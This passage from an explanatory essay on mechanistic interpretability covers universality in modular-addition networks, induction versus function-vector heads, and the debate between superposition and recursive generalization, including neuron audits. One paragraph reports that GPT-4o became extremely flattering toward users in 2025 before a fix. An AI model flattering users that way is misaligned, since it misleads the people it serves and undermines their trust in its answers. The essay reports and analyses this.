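For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. If the decoder is unreliable, the second factor can determine the answer. Suppose the right sentence fits the letters four times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as common in English. The product of the two factors is then larger for the wrong sentence, by 10 to 4. The explanation predicts which errors will occur and in which direction, even on tasks nobody has tried yet, which few circuit explanations can do.

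A model's training objective gives reason to expect certain errors, but it explains much less about how the model decodes anything. The same objective can produce a memorized table or a general procedure. Because the objective does not rule out sophisticated mechanisms, Keller and Eisenmann object to the common argument that a model trained only to predict text must merely be repeating patterns. The objective also changes as training methods do. McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely one.

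For practical purposes, a behavioural explanation can be enough. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's answers and traced it through informal analysis. OpenAI then fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, neither the diagnosis nor the fix relied on circuits or features. Potts, who works on interpretability, would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing to judge a model's risks in the near term. But he would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

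## When a mechanism found in one model counts as general

The indirect-object circuit was found in GPT-2 Small, one network from one training run. Using it to explain how language models in general choose between names assumes that other models do it the same way. The broader *universality hypothesis* holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Researchers test this hypothesis in several ways that are easy to confuse.

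| The mechanism is general over | Evidence needed | What would count against it in the name circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Interventions on prompts with new wording, formats or languages | The same heads have no effect on French sentences |
| Training runs | Many networks that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the data | A retrained GPT-2 Small finds the name in another way |
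| Architectures and sizes | The same analysis in networks with other designs or more parameters | Larger models rely on different kinds of heads |
| Tasks | Interventions that reveal the same procedure in a different task | Nothing similar happens when a model keeps track of places |

A mechanism can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might handle every possible input in one network but be absent from the next. Modular addition is a good task for studying this because researchers can check every input and train hundreds of small networks with little compute.

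### The clock and the pizza

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 uses the trigonometric method described earlier. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called *grokking*.

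In the finished network, the score of each candidate answer $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

The waves all peak at the right answer, so they reinforce one another there and largely cancel elsewhere. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the mechanism is general across inputs. The results were broadly similar for other prime moduli and numbers of layers.

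In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found what looked like a second algorithm. A clock face can illustrate the difference, since addition on it is modulo 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 and 3 lie at 300 and 90 degrees. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. The *pizza* algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, and then doubles that angle to get 30.

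The two algorithms give the right answer different amounts of support. With $w=2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus, the scores from one circle are

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is how far the average lies from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1 modulo 12. It is zero for opposite numbers, so this circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks solve this by using several circles. One of Zhong's networks, which added modulo 59, got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

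That network had constant attention, meaning it always attended to both numbers equally. When Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary attention appeared to use the clock algorithm. Moving gradually from constant to ordinary attention switched networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks had to move closer to ordinary attention before they switched. A fairly small change in design seemed enough to change the algorithm, which is evidence against either algorithm being general across architectures.

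### One algorithm beneath the variants?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested generality over tasks. Their networks learned to combine the elements of *groups*, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Doing one reordering after another always amounts to a single reordering, which the network has to predict. They proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix $\rho$, multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and score each candidate $c$ by

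$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Nanda's formula is therefore a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in seven groups and two architectures, with four training runs each. But most groups have several basic sets of matrices, and networks learned different sets in different runs. In 50 runs on the five-object task, networks most often used two of the six nontrivial sets, though some used more, and none used the largest. They concluded that the evidence favours *weak* universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, over *strong* universality, in which they share particular features and circuits.

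Later work also challenged the weak claim. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on reorderings, found a different circuit and tested it with causal experiments. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, these networks were trained under the same conditions as Chughtai's, and the result refutes the earlier claim. Researchers can therefore study many networks and still misinterpret them all in the same way.

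The rival circuit uses *cosets*, which for numbers are sets whose members share a remainder. McCracken and colleagues argue that cosets are also the key to modular addition. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, one can find the sum's remainders on division by 4 and by 3 separately. The remainder on division by 4 is 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. The remainder on division by 3 is also 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10. Only 1 is in both sets. By the Chinese remainder theorem, this method always works because 4 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1.

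A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues introduce *approximate cosets*, in which a neuron responds less strongly the further a number is from the best match, with distance depending on the frequency. Suppose two waves, with frequencies 5 and 1, both peak at the answer 1 on the clock face. The frequency-5 wave is also high at 6 and 8, which are one step of 5 away, and the frequency-1 wave is also high at the neighbours, 0 and 2. Each wave alone leaves several plausible answers, but their sum is 2 at the right answer and at most 1 anywhere else.

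McCracken and colleagues found suitable waves in networks with one to four layers, including both the clock and the pizza designs. Replacing neurons' activity with the fitted waves left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and the measured numbers closely followed a logarithmic curve. For the modulus 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to them.

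A second study by much of the same team found even less difference between clocks and pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks, as well as a clock and a pizza that Zhong's team had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group's inputs for every pair of numbers. For both of Zhong's networks, the plots showed the same flat disc, which is the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

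That conclusion depends on what one compares. As the clock-face example shows, the same network can count as unique or typical depending on how one describes it. The disc describes the inputs to the first layer of neurons, but Zhong's two networks differed considerably at the output. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that the right answer's score depends less on the distance between the two inputs, the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85.

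| Description of how a network gets 10 + 3 = 1 | Networks it fits |
|---|---|
| These particular neurons carry frequencies 1 and 5 | One network |
| The network uses frequencies 1 and 5 | Training runs that happened to learn those two |
| The network averages points on a circle and reads off the direction | Pizzas, and probably the first layer of clocks |
| The network combines waves that select overlapping approximate cosets | All the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested |
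| The network outputs the remainder | Every network that has learned the task |

Chughtai's finding against strong universality and McCracken's finding for universality are compatible because they belong in different rows, the second and the fourth. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) makes the underlying point that many circuits can implement one algorithm. Broader descriptions cover more networks but usually predict less about each one. For example, the averaging description predicts that a single circle will struggle with 1 + 7, but the coset description does not. The description in the last row explains nothing because it covers everything, and Kitcher's requirement of stringency was meant to exclude such descriptions.

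The coset description rules out some alternatives, such as a lookup table, and its predictions about frequencies succeeded, so it deserves credit. How widely it holds is less certain. Zhong and colleagues counted only about a third of their one-layer transformers as having circular number representations, and even fewer of their deeper ones. Their threshold was strict, and they examined the vectors for the numbers whereas McCracken and colleagues examined neurons, so the findings need not conflict. But an account of how networks add has to cover the remaining cases as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides some support from a very different architecture. It found periodic features and trigonometric identities in a model that generates images of the answers.

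### The dispute over in-context learning

The same questions arise for language models, where the task is much less certain. *In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can answer "dirty" without any change to its weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early, in a short period when the models became much better at using context. A change in architecture that shifted when these heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.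 For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues rated it only medium in strength.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs carry information about the task. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, then substitute that average for the head's output on a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. The head scores highly if this makes the right answer much more likely. The summed outputs of such heads form a *function vector*.

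They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads of each kind. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. Yet the two scores were correlated. In most models, the heads in each group typically reached the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score.

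Ablation can credit the wrong heads when some induction heads also carry function vectors. If two of a model's ten induction heads do, ablating all ten may hurt performance only because of those two. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects.

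The original claim about induction heads thus does not hold across model sizes, at least for learning from examples. But Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute comes from using the same name for learning from examples and for better prediction later in a text.

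The two kinds of head are also linked during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads do both jobs and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. Suppressing induction heads during training would test the stepping-stone idea more directly.

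Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. They mixed repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters, while keeping compute fixed. Induction heads became more active, but the models did not consistently get better at learning from examples. Still, ablating the top induction heads did more harm than ablating random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. This harm seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result, but the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads may explain it, because Sabry and Belz compared induction heads only with random heads.

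Function-vector heads also have limits. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors generalize across inputs in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as open-ended English examples, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across question formats.

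For example, when Llama 3.1 70B was about to translate "salty" into French, adding the antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The vector therefore represents the format as well as the relation. However, when Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, the same heads drove the answers, so the heads' causal role generalizes better than the content of their vectors.

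A different set of heads represented the relation much more independently of format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three formats, but their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors in the format where function vectors work best. A model's most abstract representation therefore need not be the one that most affects its output.

There is also some evidence of generality across tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, and traced the adjustment to a group of heads that together supply "add one". The structure is similar to an induction circuit, except that the heads supply a function instead of a copied word. Adding these heads' outputs to a prompt that only repeats numbers also shifts the answer towards the next number, and similar mechanisms appeared in several language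 models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the core principle of induction survives in larger models, although the mechanism becomes more complex. That is reasonable if the principle is only retrieving something from context by matching patterns, but a principle that broad doesn't justify crediting the original induction heads with a large model's accuracy on new tasks.

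### When the components change

Tigges and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of stability across training and model size. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Tigges and colleagues found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent while the components that take part change considerably. The mechanism is therefore a better candidate for general credit than its components, since a claim that a specific neuron detects indirect objects may be true of one snapshot and false a few thousand training steps later.

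Newer tests, which Biderman and colleagues also review, are less reassuring. Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of a word appear in different layers in different training runs. The algorithm could still be the same in each run, with only its location changing. But Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and linked differences in their attention patterns to differences in how they handled unfamiliar inputs. Networks that do equally well on ordinary tests can have different mechanisms, so a claim of generality needs tests on inputs where the candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs.

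### Must an explanation include a history?

Biderman and colleagues argue that interpretability should focus much more on where mechanisms come from. A trained model is a snapshot of a process, so they consider asking why it gave a certain answer useful but "fundamentally limited" as science. For them, the deeper question is why the model developed that behaviour. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property from the training set-up, correct a training run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

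One of their examples is the *selective neuron*, which responds mainly to one class of image. Researchers found that these neurons harm performance, though they had looked like natural units of explanation. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) then traced them to early training, where they arose as a by-product. Zhong's pizza networks may contain a similar by-product. Their extra circles would help with opposite numbers but reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles formed early to cover the main circles' weak points and became largely redundant when *weight decay*, a pressure towards smaller weights, pruned the network.

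In both cases, though, experiments on the finished network were enough to show that the parts contribute little. The history explains why they are there. If $x$ is the input, $W$ the weights and $H$ the training history, then

$$P(\text{output}\mid x,W,H)=P(\text{output}\mid x,W)$$

Two networks with the same weights give the same answers and respond identically to every ablation, even if one is a copy that never went through training. The tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues compiled from a program was never trained, yet its mechanism fully explains its outputs. So an explanation of *how* a network gets from 10 + 3 to 1 doesn't need to include how the network was trained.

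Explaining why the network learned a trigonometric circuit instead of a table of answers requires its training history, since both fit the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked two losses during training: the loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. The circuit had been growing steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped, and the jump came while weight decay was removing the memorized answers. This history explains the sudden improvement, which no analysis of the finished network could do. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished mechanism first, because they needed its frequencies to define the two losses.

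The best reason to study training is that it can support claims about models nobody has examined. Without a theory of what produces a mechanism, researchers can only look for it in more networks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a theory might look like. It proves that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and it finds that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so for long contexts, doubling the length should roughly quadruple that time. The proof covers only this simplified setting, but it yields a prediction about networks that nobody has trained yet.

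A mechanism's training history can also mislead researchers if they treat it as a substitute for studying the mechanism. Induction heads appeared just as models got better at using context, but later ablations supported a smaller role for them than that timing suggested. Sabry and Belz made those heads more active and got no reliable improvement. How much history an explanation needs depends on what it explains. An explanation of one answer needs none, while a claim that transformers tend to learn a certain mechanism needs either a theory of training or a broad sample of trained models. Studying only the finished network cannot settle a claim about development, such as the idea that neurons acquire related meanings as they grow.

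## Why one neuron responds to several things: superposition or recursive generalization

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped make superposition the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons, argued that it was mostly wrong. He proposed *recursive generalization* instead, the idea that neurons acquire related meanings as they grow. Either explanation would cover millions of neurons if it were right, so it would earn far more explanatory credit than an explanation of one circuit.

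### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron makes it hard to explain a network by its circuits, because its activity doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and each of its connections could relate to either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls such neurons a roadblock for the original research on circuits.

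According to the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, researchers who tested neurons like the one that responds to cats and cars found that only cats and cars activated them. If these neurons detected something cats and cars have in common, such as sleekness, they should also have responded to snakes and ferrets.

*Zoom In* also described the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata, who had found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

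### The toy model

Storing things this way lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and would need several for dogs alone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks to find out when storing more features than there are dimensions improves performance.

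The input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the original:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training minimizes the error, weighted by how important each feature is:

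$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of these directions depends on sparsity, or how rarely the features are active. If the features are usually active, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. Without the ReLU, it does this at any sparsity. As the features become rarer, the network stores more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in other shapes, such as a pentagon, which can fit all five 72 degrees apart.

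The price is interference. Two neighbours on the pentagon overlap by $\cos 72^\circ\approx0.31$, and two features that are not neighbours overlap by $\cos144^\circ\approx-0.81$. If the vectors have length 1, $b$ is zero and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)=(1,\ 0.31,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.31)$$

The ReLU removes two false signals, but both neighbours of feature 1 still look weakly active. Lengthening the vectors to about 1.2 and setting every entry of $b$ to −0.45 removes those two signals as well, so the output is $(1,0,0,0,0)$. But if features 1 and 3 are both fully active, they nearly cancel, and the output is $(0,0.45,0,0,0)$, which is zero for both active features and positive for feature 2, which is absent.

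Such collisions are rarer when features are sparse. If each of the five features is active half the time, at least two are active together on 81% of inputs. If each is active 5% of the time, that happens on only 2.3% of inputs. At that sparsity, a network that dropped three features would miss an active feature on 14% of inputs, so occasionally confusing features does less harm than dropping them.

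Suppose the two dimensions are neurons and feature 1 points along the first. That neuron also responds to features 2 and 5, which are next to feature 1 on the pentagon. There are 12 ways to arrange five features around a pentagon, and all 12 work equally well if the features are equally important and independent. Which features share a neuron then depends on chance during training. Cammarata mainly objects to this arbitrariness.

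A mixed neuron is not enough to establish superposition, though. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways in which mixed neurons can arise. In the simplest, the features are at right angles but do not line up with the neurons, for example

$$h_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two features share two dimensions and do not interfere. The other two ways involve features that the network represents nonlinearly, and combinations that do not break down into features.

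### Cammarata's rereading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata presented his case as a working hypothesis. He had gone back to the images that most activate 4e:55, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and decided it was a V shape. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables and fox faces, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

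This contradicts the earlier report that only cats and cars activate such neurons. It is also the best evidence in the essay, because "V shape" includes pictures that nobody would have chosen for looking like cats or cars, and excludes others. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, and according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. One could distinguish the two readings by editing a photograph to make a cat's face round without changing its fur, eyes or whiskers. If the neuron mainly detects the shape, its activation should drop sharply.

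Cammarata also rejects the dog circuit, because no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, and because he knows of no other published circuit like it.

In Cammarata's own pattern, recursive generalization, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and grows to detect related things. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata compares this growth to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. He first described the idea in a 2021 paper on image models, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

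The essay gives five possible reasons why nobody has a good explanation for a neuron:

1. *Bad tools.* One tool found unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic. Often the neuron was detecting that "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words.
2. *Bad explanations*, which researchers produce with those tools.
3. *Bad learning*, because of the network's architecture, its training data or something else.
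4. *Recursive generalization.*
5. *Superposition.*

The evidence for bad learning comes from InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Since the layer had no more neurons than before, a simple shortage of neurons can't have been the whole problem. But he also says that architectural faults had made the later layers "overflow", and a layer that cannot use all its capacity may be under the same pressure as a layer that is too small. The retrained network therefore doesn't show how the original neurons became mixed. His evidence for that comes from retraining the original design and following its least interpretable neurons, which he says came to respond to nearby, reasonable features.

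### What each pattern predicts

Both patterns can account for a neuron with several meanings after the fact. They differ in what they lead one to expect beforehand.

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings that share a neuron | Ones that rarely occur together, otherwise arbitrary | Ones with a link in form, context or use |
| Order in training | No particular order | Each new meaning branches off from an earlier one |
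| Two meanings at once | They interfere, and other neurons have to sort them out | Little conflict, because later layers use what they share |
| A smaller network | More unrelated meanings in each neuron | Coarser meanings, such as one neuron for all cars |

The pentagon example explains the left column's entry on shared meanings. Interference does harm only when two features are active together, so the best features to combine are those that rarely occur together. On this account, cat faces and car fronts are a good pair because few photographs are close-ups of both, while "Diy" and "do it yourself" are a poor pair because they often appear in the same article. A researcher could therefore count how often a neuron's meanings occur together and compare that with random pairs of meanings.

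The prediction about order follows from how networks learn. If a neuron's activation is $f(w\cdot x)$, one training step changes its incoming weights by an amount proportional to

$$f'(w\cdot x)\,x$$

For a ReLU, $f'$ is zero whenever the neuron is inactive, so the neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it. "Diy" contains "iy", so a neuron for "iy" can learn from texts about diy and pick up words that occur there. It can't learn Korean this way if it never responds to Korean. At the start of training, however, random weights make a typical neuron active on about half of all inputs, so it could pick up unrelated meanings then. Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would show whether neurons more often gain meanings in this early period or later, from inputs related to what they already respond to.

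A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, so one that stored two unrelated concepts should add both every time it is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found this interference in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps with questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password crackers and the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These results are good evidence against unrelated concepts sharing a neuron's output. They are weaker evidence for recursive generalization, because a neuron could have acquired both uses of "John" without one developing from the other.

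The results on model size also favour Cammarata's account so far. He trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The small ones had coarser neurons rather than more mixed ones.

### Where superposition still has support

Elhage and colleagues defined superposition as having more features than dimensions, so it can occur without neurons. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 vocabulary tokens, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so at most 768 token vectors could all be at right angles to one another. If each token counts as a feature, some superposition is unavoidable. Tokens also suit the toy model because each position in the text holds only one. Even if Cammarata were right about every neuron, superposition would still deserve credit for explaining how a model fits its vocabulary into the residual stream.

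The toy models also show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, and that a network can compute with features stored this way, at least for something as simple as an absolute value. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far this applied to real networks. They found preliminary evidence linking superposition to *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Interference might explain the link. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, increasing each of those by only 0.1 raises the first feature's reading by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$, as much as if the feature were fully present. But a network can also be fragile for other reasons, so adversarial examples alone don't show that it uses superposition.

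Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of support. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used them to look in the network's early layers for curve detectors that single neurons had not revealed. Superposition predicts directions spread over several neurons, but merely rotating the features would also produce them, as in the two-neuron example above. Autoencoders can also produce features with good labels even in random networks, so finding such features is not enough to decide between these explanations.

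Some very mixed neurons also remain to be explained. In a small one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored the interpretability of that model's neurons out of 14, and the median score was 0. Neurons in larger models may well be less mixed, but that would not explain this one.

### The audits

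The most widely reported numbers in the dispute come from *audits*, in which researchers sample neurons and count how many they can explain. The first was a 2023 OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL, a model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata had started the project, and Bills and colleagues described it in a paper. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that captured more than half of the variance, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes.

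Cammarata has now sampled 500 of the same model's neurons using modern AI tools, and the Hindustan Times reports that he judges about 70% to have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model is the same, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

The standard did change a great deal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand, always for the same word, and otherwise varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. The strong activations contribute about 0.1 to the variance and the weak ones 0.16. An explanation that predicts every strong activation perfectly and none of the weak ones captures

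$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.16}\approx 38\%$$

of the variance. It would fail a test that requires half, although most people would agree that the neuron has one main job. The obvious remedy is to score the new explanations of those 500 neurons with the 2023 method. That would show how much of the improvement comes from better explanations.

For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, Cammarata counts *neuron poles* instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$:

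$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can activate strongly with either sign. When its activation is negative, the neuron adds the opposite vector to the stream. A *pole* is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

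Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects, but it makes the numbers look better. A neuron that is positive for Colorado and negative for recipes responds to two unrelated things, yet both its poles are clean. If every neuron were like this, an audit of poles would find 100% of them clean. The 1.7% and 90% figures differ in model, unit, tools and standard, so Zvi Mowshowitz is right in *I Can See Everything* that the two are not a like-for-like comparison.

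Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump activates most strongly for Trump himself and more weakly for MAGA hats and people around him. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata finds that about 97% of the neurons in the smaller samples he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

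### The companion paper

The technical paper promised in the essay appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router chooses a few groups of neurons (the "experts") for each token and leaves the rest unused.

They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into *modes*, or computational roles. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but they write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

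They also tested descriptions that AI agents had written. A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy because random text is rarely about a neuron's topic. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This test supports giving the descriptions more explanatory credit than the 95% result does, because it is an intervention. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

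A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), complicates the finding about sparsity. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of one token would still be very long. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity seemed to come from how the router sorts tokens, though inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

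None of these results tests recursive generalization directly. A neuron with a few distinct modes might have grown them from a common origin, or it might hold a few unrelated features in superposition. The companion paper concentrates on what a neuron does and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. This fits a change in Cammarata's thinking. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says he now sees neurons as controlling what flows through the network, so whether a neuron has a single meaning is "almost the wrong question". That may be a better way to study neurons, but there is still less evidence for the claim about how they grow than for the claim that researchers can describe them.

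### The objections

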